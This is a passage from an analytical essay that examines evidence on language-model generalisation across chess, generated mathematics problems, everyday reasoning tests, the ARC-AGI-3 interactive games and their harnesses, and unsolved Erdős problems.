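Raising GPT-5 from minimal to moderate reasoning cut its average loss per move by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in near positions and 65% in artificial ones. It still lost about 2.99 pawns per move in artificial positions, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

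Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning of this kind mainly amplifies memorisation. Their main evidence is that reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens in familiar positions but only 3.8% in artificial ones. However, this measure mostly reflects how long the model worked on each position. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on an artificial one, so even eliminating the loss through perfect play in the artificial positions would have meant a reduction of only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

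They also point out that the loss in artificial positions was 16 times the loss in familiar ones with minimal reasoning and 25 times with moderate reasoning. But the ratio rose because the loss in familiar positions became very small, and the difference between the two losses fell from about 795 to 287. The near positions improved most in proportion, and none of them were in the database, so better retrieval of remembered positions is a poor explanation for their improvement.

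The study's comparison of generations has a similar problem, because it uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and so leaves out most of what the newer model could do. With that setting, progress on unfamiliar problems looks slow. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss fell by 70% in familiar positions but by only 6% in artificial ones.

#### Check, cut-off answers and reading the board

The artificial positions were harder for a reason that had little to do with novelty. In 54% of them the player to move was in check, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check must end the threat to the king, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the artificial positions where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it was not.

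That second figure is good evidence of generalisation. The model had to apply the rules to arrangements of pieces unlike anything in ordinary chess, and it broke them in less than 1% of attempts. Novelty did matter for non-reasoning models. In positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the near set to 51.7% in the artificial set.

Output limits affected one model, Claude. Pleiss and colleagues capped its answers at 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on artificial positions reached the cap. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72% to 54%. All 200 began with written reasoning, although the instructions asked for only a move and a short explanation in a fixed format. Pleiss and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure to follow instructions, but it is not evidence of how well Claude plays chess.

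The study has no human baseline. Pleiss and colleagues expect people to play more slowly in strange positions but still legally, and they cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan. In that experiment, both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when looking for checks, even when unfamiliar letters replaced the usual chess symbols. But spotting a check is easier than choosing a move, and people who had to read a position from a line of text, with no board or paper, would probably make some illegal moves too. The instructions also banned tools, but a model with ordinary chess software could check whether a move was legal before playing it.

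### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

Neither Alice's family nor a strange chess position requires a new method. *OMEGA*, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, includes some that do. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, presented at a conference in 2025, separate three kinds of generalisation, and pair problems for training with different ones for testing:

| Kind | Training problems | Test problem |
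|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a harder case | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two skills together | Find the highest common factor of two numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: a new method | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts | Count the $n$-letter words that can be made from $n-1$ copies each of three letters |

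The usual way to solve the training problem in the last row is to go through the cases one at a time. There are 30 words with one C, 60 with two and 40 with three, for a total of 130. For words of $n$ letters, that method becomes very long. It is easier to ignore the limit on copies at first, which gives $3^n$ words, and then subtract the words that break it. Only the three words made of one letter repeated $n$ times do so, so the answer is $3^n - 3$.

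#### Commercial models on harder cases

Sun and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, all released between January and April 2025. Accuracy was near 100% on the simplest problems and fell towards zero on the most complex. In *OMEGA*, a summary of the study for the research institute Ai2, Dziri (2025) reports that two or three extra steps could reduce accuracy from 80% to almost nothing. She infers that the models had learned patterns for problems of a certain complexity, not the underlying method.

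Occasional slips would not produce such a steep fall. If a model solves 80% of ten-step problems and its slips are independent, it should solve about 75% of thirteen-step problems. But the work can grow much faster than the number of steps. An octagon has 28 sides and diagonals and a 12-sided polygon has 66, so the larger polygon has about 35 times as many sets of four lines that could form a rectangle. A clever method can avoid most of the work of checking these sets case by case.

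Sun and colleagues attribute some failures on the harder problems to the models avoiding tedious calculation rather than making arithmetic mistakes. The models had no tools. The researchers used programs to work out the correct answers, so a model allowed to write and run its own program could probably have solved many of the problems. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how the models handle long calculations in text than about what they could do with a computer.

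Output length is a less likely explanation, since Sun and colleagues checked that the problems fitted within the models' limits. Dziri also reports that in about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Those errors are failures of checking more than of method.

#### What reinforcement learning transferred

The second half of the study used small open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each setting, the researchers trained a model on 1,000 problems with reinforcement learning, then tested it on more problems of the same kind and on problems of the new kind.

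| Kind | Change on the kind used in training | Change on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Up 38 points on average | Up 19 points on average |
| Compositional | Large gains on some skills, such as 13% to 69% for rotating polygons | Usually up by less than 6 points |
| Transformative | Gains of up to 56 points | Often still 0% after training |

The exploratory gains were largest in logic puzzles, where accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on puzzles of the trained complexity and reached 83% on harder ones. So the model clearly learned more than the answers to 1,000 puzzles. But accuracy on the hardest common-factor problems remained at 3%, even after the researchers added intermediate levels of difficulty to the training.

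The compositional result is less clear than it looks in the table. In a separate comparison, scores on the original pairs of skills rose by 7.5 to 15 points, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced one or both skills. Training on separate skills seems to have helped only when the skills were closely related.

Training sometimes made the model worse at finding a new method. Its success rate on transformative problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows) fell from 70% to 40%. The model had become much better at the standard method and apparently kept using it where it did not work.

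People do this too. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that people who had practised one method on a series of water-jug puzzles often kept using it when a simpler one was available. Some of OMEGA's problems would also defeat most adults. One asks for the solution of

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0.$$

Substituting $x = t - 2/t$ turns the equation into $t^5 - 32/t^5 = 4$, which is a quadratic in $t^5$ and gives $x = \sqrt[5]{8} - \sqrt[5]{4}$. Few people would think of that substitution unless they had seen a similar one, so failing to find it does not distinguish a model from a typical person.

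The training results apply most directly to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a narrow set of problems. Liang and colleagues got better results with an even smaller model, which suggests that training on different examples might have transferred further. OMEGA tested no commercial models from 2026. Language models have since solved open mathematical problems, which makes it hard to argue that they can never find a new method.

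### Breadth in everyday reasoning

A model might handle new problems well only in subjects where developers have concentrated its training, such as mathematics and programming. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 365 original problems and 1,095 variations, none of which requires more than school-level knowledge. The problems cover eight kinds of difficulty, including misleading information, uncertainty and choosing the best strategy.

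One example gives fifteen clues about five strangers standing in order of age, with the youngest on the left. It asks for the product of every age that stranger C could be. Two of the strangers are 12, one is 35, and the other four ages add up to 51. Stranger D is also five years older than B. That leaves three possible sets of ages:

- 7, 12, 12, 20 and 35
- 10, 12, 12, 17 and 35
- 11, 12, 12, 16 and 35

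A is from Morocco and the person second from the left is from South Africa, so A cannot be second. Since A also stands next to B, this rules out the sets that start with 7 and 11. In the remaining set, C can be either 12 or 35, and the answer is $12 \times 35 = 420$. Most of the clues about clothes and shoes are distractions. The problem needs no specialist knowledge, but many adults would get it wrong or give up.

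Liu and colleagues tested 26 models and published the results in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 62.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 60.8% and GLM-5 at 59.9%. GPT-5 scored 58.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.6%. The study included some models from early 2026, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but predates GPT-6 Astra.

Liu and colleagues contrast these scores with near-perfect results in mathematics and physics, and conclude that models' reasoning depends heavily on the subject. Their choice of problems weakens this conclusion, because they removed those that leading models could easily solve, which lowers similar models' scores on the rest. Suppose a model can solve 900 out of 1,000 everyday problems. If the researchers discard 800 of the ones it can solve, it will solve only 100 of the remaining 200, and its score will fall from 90% to 50% without any change in its ability.

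The score of 62.8% therefore shows that researchers could still find a varied set of problems requiring no specialist knowledge on which Gemini 3 Pro often failed. It is not an estimate of how often the model solves everyday problems. A human score on the same set would help show how serious those failures are, especially since the problems are long and intricate.

Other explanations for the low scores are weaker. Liu and colleagues corrected ambiguous wording before the final tests and allowed each model its maximum output length. They also checked 1,460 grading decisions by hand and found that 99.6% were correct.

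The variety of problems in General365 is a strength. In many reasoning tests, a program fills in a few templates repeatedly, so a model can improve its score by learning the templates. To measure variety, the researchers matched each problem with its closest neighbour and had Gemini 3 Pro rate how similar the two solutions were, from 0 for unrelated to 5 for essentially the same. The average was 2.16 for General365, compared with 4.71 for BIG-Bench Hard and 4.80 for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, two older collections. The ratings come from one of the models being tested, but the difference is large.

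Gemini 3 Pro's scores were also fairly even across the eight kinds of difficulty, ranging from 50.8% for choosing an optimal strategy to 68.8% for working out unstated information. Its performance was much more even than that of GPT-6 Astra, which could do research mathematics but made poor judgements about parked cars. Some of the evenness may come from how the problems were selected, since removing the easy ones would lower scores most where models were strongest.

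## What unfamiliar interactive games show

The word problems, chess positions and mathematics questions all came with a stated goal. At the highest level of novelty, a system gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests this. The best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, but part of the rise came from changes to the software around the models.

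### From grid puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The second version requires longer chains of reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the games, people spend an average of about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds on one from the second.

On both versions, language models did badly at first but then improved quickly. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in an especially expensive configuration. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 started at 3%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra now scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0%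 on ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet attributes much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 to what he calls "preemptive brute forcing". In a Fast Company interview excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he says AI companies tried to guess every possible puzzle in advance. The ARC-AGI-3 paper explains how this could work. A model writes puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating the cycle can produce millions of puzzles. ARC Prize has evidence that models know the puzzle format, but no evidence of how much such practice raised their scores.

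ARC Prize designed the games to make this kind of practice less useful. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the remaining 55 are for a competition with tighter security. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

The designers also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two games in the set, they asked whether one program could play both while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This practical test is related to Chollet's complexity measure, since two games with much in common have a short joint solution.

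### What the player sees and does

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A model receives the grid as text. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reflexes don't help.

In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover what the keys do and that the aim is to recreate a pattern in the top left corner.

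Like the puzzles, the games assume only core knowledge, which here includes gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial without words, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The developers ran players that chose actions at random for up to a million steps to make sure luck alone would not win the later levels.

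Instructions would spare the player much of the work that the test is supposed to measure. ARC Prize divides this work into four abilities: exploration (trying things to get information), modelling (turning the results into rules that predict what will happen next), goal-setting (working out what counts as winning), and planning and execution (finding a sequence of moves that wins). The prompt given to a model states only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, without explaining what counts as winning.

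### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public, without selecting for special skills, for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each candidate game for up to 30 minutes, having never seen it before. A game qualified if at least two of the ten completed every level.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

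The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values, so if four of the ten testers complete a level in 14, 17, 20 and 31 actions, the baseline is 20. The six who didn't finish don't affect it, so on hard levels the baseline reflects a better-than-average player.

If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the AI system takes $a_l$, its score for the level is

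$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

On the level with a baseline of 20, a system that took 25 actions would score $(20/25)^2 = 64\%$, and one that took 40 would score 25%. ARC Prize stops a run when a level has taken five times the baseline, so the lowest possible score for completing a level is 4%. A system scores nothing for a level it does not complete. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for many slow levels. (The paper's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but the printed formula squares the limit and allows about 132%.)

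Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

and the overall result is the average across games. In a six-level game, a system that played the first five levels at the baseline rate and failed the last would get $15/21 \approx 71\%$. A system that completed all six with 25% more actions than the baseline would get 64%. An overall score in the sixties can therefore mean that the system got stuck, that it played inefficiently, or both.

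### Scores at launch and after

These are the official results on the semi-private games, without the memory settings that OpenAI later recommended:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, at launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Next releases | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
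| | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The previous summer, a much simpler program had scored higher than the launch models, though on only three hidden games. It won a preview competition with 12.58% by learning which actions changed the picture and then trying as many of them as possible. Broad search could evidently complete some levels, which is one reason the scoring formula penalises extra actions so heavily.

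ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find the causes of the near-zero scores. AI coding assistants made a first pass, and people checked the findings. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. By its fourth step in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found the key that rotates the container, and by its sixth it had seen the paint, but it never combined the two to make the pattern.

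The models also often mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks, but the game was about combinations of keys. In the other games it referred to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. This is a clear case of training data hurting performance on unfamiliar inputs, because the model spent its moves testing the rules of the wrong game.

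Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions, working from the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter until the second level, where the player had to match shapes and push them. The model kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Completing one level is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a game, and completing several in a row is much better.

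Some of the failures that ARC Prize attributed to the models in these replays may have had another cause. ARC Prize describes GPT-5.5 as naming the right idea and then drifting to other theories, and a model would probably do this if it could not see its own earlier reasoning.

### What happened when models could remember

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said it would use a minimal harness, with the same prompt for every model and no tools. It reasoned that people who know the games can build a lot of their own intelligence into a harness. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a specialised harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. In another, it scored 0% either way.

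OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the minimal harness was distorting the results. After each move, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, which the model produces before its visible reply. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

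OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning from one move to the next and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text it produced fell to a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI ran the experiment itself and had an interest in the result, but the improvement makes sense, since a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work the game out again every time.

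When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, including preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
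| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning set to "none" than to "low". ARC Prize does not explain this, but a model without private reasoning may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the 96.7% with the Provider Adapter is not evidence that Astra can play without thinking. Memory between moves still mattered much more for this model than the reasoning setting. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

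### Is retained reasoning outside help?

People who favour the lower score can point out that the Standard harness lets Astra write down anything, so if it loses track of a game, it has failed to take the right notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone. The Standard harness also gives every developer's model the same interface, whereas adapters differ between companies.

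On the other hand, ARC Prize's human testers kept their own thoughts from one move to the next. Nobody would measure a person's ability to learn a game by erasing each of their theories as soon as they acted on it. The settings are also general. OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT, and they contain no information about the games. *ARC-AGI-3* itself predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would become part of commercial models. It notes that chain-of-thought reasoning began as outside software before companies trained models to do it.

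Chollet's response to OpenAI's July experiment gives a workable rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company did not design for this test, as long as anyone who pays for API access can use them. He also accepts that settings would then differ between companies, provided each company reports its settings and the cost.

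By that rule, the adapter is part of the system and 99.9% is a legitimate score. Retained reasoning preserves what the model has worked out but adds no information about how to win. The Duke harness is more doubtful because its builders had particular public games in mind. The 62.7% is still a useful measure of how well Astra plays when it can carry forward almost nothing but its own notes.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that the adapter is proprietary and that rival developers can't use it with their own models, which makes comparisons between companies harder. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call. Live Science also reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. On ARC-AGI-3, the difference between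 the two scores came from what the model could remember, not from hints in a prompt.

OpenAI's launch table deserves more criticism than the adapter does, because it compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol, which had played without the new settings. OpenAI estimated that Sol would score roughly 30% with the same harness as Astra, according to a note on the page quoted in an online discussion of the launch. TNW compares the two under the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra is far ahead of its predecessor on either basis, so TNW's title is only half right, since the harness raised the score but the change of model raised it more.

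Scores on the public games need much more caution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a 100% score on them, reported in July for a custom system at a cost of $2,986. ARC Prize had already released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. Outside researchers usually have to use the public games because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic work. For instance, *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to model their surroundings, used all 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total.

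Human-made additions don't always help. In June, Tufa Labs won a competition prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running code. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse, and that the gains came from better base models and from giving the model pictures of the board as well as text.

### What Astra's replays show

Astra's notes are compact, and parts of them look like algebra. In one game with mechanisms that extend and rotate, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the mechanisms of colour 8 and colour 10. Another note matched each operation to the coordinates of the control that performs it. In a different game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying (nothing), and the direction it faces.

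These notes separate a game's state from its rules and from the plan, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. They are good evidence that Astra had a working model of the games and was not just trying keys until something happened. But they show only what Astra wrote down, and ARC Prize could not see the private reasoning that the adapter preserved.

The action counts are stronger evidence. In the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize thought AI systems might solve the games but would need much more exploration than people. It now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because a leading model that understands the mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as people.

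The comparison with people is not quite even. ARC Prize paid testers a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished, which rewarded finishing quickly but not saving actions. With a limit of 30 minutes, pressing a key to see what happens is often a better use of time than thinking for a minute. A model can produce thousands of words of reasoning before each move without lowering its score. Astra's result therefore shows that it needed less experience of the games than people did, but not that it needed less thought.

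Astra was also more expensive, at about $340 per game for its best run, compared with about $13 per game attempted for the human testers, before bonuses. The price of computation is irrelevant to whether a system can learn, but it would matter under a definition that included cost in efficiency.

ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code in a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. It then used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened, much as a programmer might when studying an unfamiliar system. ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no computer to program or paper to write on.

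### What ARC Prize concludes

In March, *ARC-AGI-3* defined beating the test as matching human action efficiency, on average, on games the system had never seen before. Astra did this with the adapter. ARC Prize accepts that the model "matched and surpassed human parity" by this measure, and calls the result a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and co-founder Mike Knoop wrote afterwards, according to TNW, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize has not changed its standard. Its definition of AGI covers *any* skill that people can learn, and 55 short games are a small sample of those skills.

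The result does count against another claim in the March paper, that the leading models could reason well only in fields where they had enough knowledge and where a program could check their answers during training. ARC Prize thought the term "jagged intelligence" was imprecise because the models were still bound to the tasks their developers had trained them on. Astra later learned dozens of hidden games that used little outside knowledge. The claim could still be true only if OpenAI had trained the model on many similar games.

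OpenAI says that the adapter's settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that statement covers only the harness, not the training data. If the model had practised on similar games, the test would move down the ladder of novelty, perhaps from the fifth rung to the third. The score would still be meaningful, because the private games use different mechanics from the public ones, and a model that had practised on imitations would still have had to apply its skill to rules it had not seen.

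A reply to a forum comment by intenex quotes Chollet as predicting in February 2026 that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". He added that "numbers will go up fast" if the large companies targeted it directly, as he believed they had done with ARC-AGI-2. Astra reached 99.9% about seven months later. This early result could be due to deliberate practice on the benchmark or to models improving faster than he expected, and his forecast alone is not enough to tell which.

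### What closed, deterministic games leave out

The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can often confirm a rule with a single well-chosen move. Outside such games, evidence is usually noisy. For example, by the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs to try two treatments about 90 times each to tell a 70% success rate from a 50% one. The games hardly test the ability to judge how much evidence is enough and when to act without it, which is a large part of practical intelligence.

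The games are also closed-ended. The player gets no instructions, but a designer has already decided what counts as winning, and the game signals when the player succeeds. ARC Prize's "goal-setting" is therefore the ability to discover a goal someone else has set. A scientist choosing a research question has no hidden answer to find, and may not learn for years whether the choice was good. ARC Prize says it is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

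People also had at most half an hour for each game, so the games provide little evidence about how well a player can learn skills that take months of practice, such as speaking a foreign language, or remember them afterwards. Unlike drivers and nurses, players can stop to think without anything changing, and they can reverse many mistakes with an undo key or a restart.

The games leave out language, culture and real objects, which makes the test fairer to people from different backgrounds but also excludes much of what adults use their intelligence for. Astra often misjudges everyday scenes, such as those in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which the games don't include. Its results on the games make it more plausible that it could learn to judge such scenes. Testing this would require giving Astra and a group of people the same amount of practice at an everyday skill new to both, and comparing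 how much they improved.

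## Whether strengths and weaknesses follow the training data

There are two main explanations for why language models are so uneven. One, which can be called the coverage hypothesis, is that a model is strong where its developers trained it heavily and weak almost everywhere else. The other, the transfer hypothesis, is that training teaches methods that also work far from the training examples, and that the remaining gaps have specific causes such as poor perception or a lack of memory.

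Both hypotheses allow that training matters. They disagree about how quickly ability declines as tasks become less like the training data, and this leads to different predictions:

| Situation | Coverage hypothesis | Transfer hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A task unlike anything in training | Usually fails, even if people find it easy | Usually succeeds, unless a specific weakness gets in the way |
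| Developers add training data for one weak spot | That spot improves and related ones hardly do | Related abilities improve too |
| A problem that nobody has solved | Succeeds only if known solutions to similar problems are close | Sometimes succeeds with an unexpected approach |

If the coverage hypothesis is true, unevenness is evidence against generality, because a model's gaps are the tasks its training didn't cover, and any unforeseen task is likely to be one of them. If the transfer hypothesis is true, a gap may be more like an intelligent adult's inability to drive. GPT-6 Astra's results on hidden games favour the transfer hypothesis, unless OpenAI trained it on many similar games.

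### Practice and data choices

Andrej Karpathy, who coined the phrase "jagged intelligence", proposed an influential version of the coverage hypothesis. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says that a neural network can become extremely good at a task if the task is verifiable. This depends on how far an AI can "practice" the task. To practice, the system must be able to restart after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one scored automatically.

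Proving a theorem in Lean, where software checks every step, meets all three conditions. Advising a couple on whether to move house meets none of them, because the couple will probably move only once, the results take years to appear, and no program can score the advice. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei likewise expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks. According to a New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times, reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, but a good answer is harder to define in creative writing and philosophy.

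Karpathy also attributes uneven abilities to the developers' choice of data. In notes on his views in *Jagged Intelligence*, cussid-huaz writes that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. This second-hand anecdote is weak evidence about GPT-4, but it shows how outsiders could mistake a decision about data for a general improvement.

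Verifiability explains the models' strengths better than their weaknesses. Whether a car will fit between two others has a definite answer, and a program could easily score a model's attempts against photographs that people had labelled. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, asked several chatbots a question that also has a definite, easily scored answer. He said he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. The Irish Times reports that they told him to walk. One plausible cause is that people usually recommend walking such short distances, and the chatbots gave the same advice even though the car had to get to the shop. But that is a guess, and unless someone has checked the training data, any failure can be explained by saying that the developers did not train the model for the task.

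Weak spots often shrink in newer models, as the fall in Gemini's jaggedness index illustrated. Both hypotheses can explain this too. Developers may have added data for each known weakness, or the models may have improved at many things at once. To distinguish the two, someone would need to know what data the developers added and whether abilities they did not target also improved.

### A cipher and two kinds of sentence

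*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested the influence of training data more directly, in an experiment on GPT-4. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that because developers train language models to predict probable text, a model's accuracy should depend on how probable the correct answer is, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

One such task was decoding a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "uryyb". This is the same as Zhao and colleagues' "rotate" operation. The decoding rule is the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of probable sentences and only 13% of improbable ones.

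This is good evidence that training affects performance on a task with a fixed rule, but weaker evidence that the model had not learned the rule. A solver that decodes each letter correctly 96.7% of the time will get a whole 60-letter sentence right only about 13% of the time, since $0.967^{60} \approx 0.13$. If the sentence is ordinary, the solver can use context to correct many of its errors, as a person would. The difference could therefore come from a mostly correct method combined with reliance on context.

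GPT-4 is now very old, but in 2024 McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was also more accurate when the answer was probable, even though it did much better than earlier models on unusual versions of familiar tasks. The effect of answer probability therefore persisted after one major change in training, though this does not show how large it is in current models.

### Problems that nobody had solved

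Open mathematical problems are another test of the transfer hypothesis, because a model cannot copy a solution that does not exist. The test works only if the problems are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom's website had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of a solution.

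FrontierMath Erdős makes this mistake less likely. Bloom chose its 68 problems for their interest and difficulty, and most had received a lot of attention from mathematicians. A problem qualified only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In the fixed-budget run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted only complete proofs in Lean, so the score may understate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from an earlier result, in which an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

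One of Astra's two solutions concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The aim is to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which two colours are enough for every finite piece after a few lines are removed. They suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours, however few lines were removed. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough for the whole graph if the number of lines that must be removed grows slowly enough with the size of the piece.

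Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931 that was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest of $n$ such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, and Astra showed that no such fraction exists. This solution cost $405, which was over the benchmark's limit, so it did not count towards the score.

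With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved the colouring problem in all six attempts. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six solutions contained three distinct arguments, which a model reciting one memorised proof would be unlikely to produce. However, Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 other problems without solving any of them, so success on problems of this difficulty was still uncommon.

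### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

A newer, unreleased OpenAI model has produced far more results, though many are harder to assess. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised another 14.

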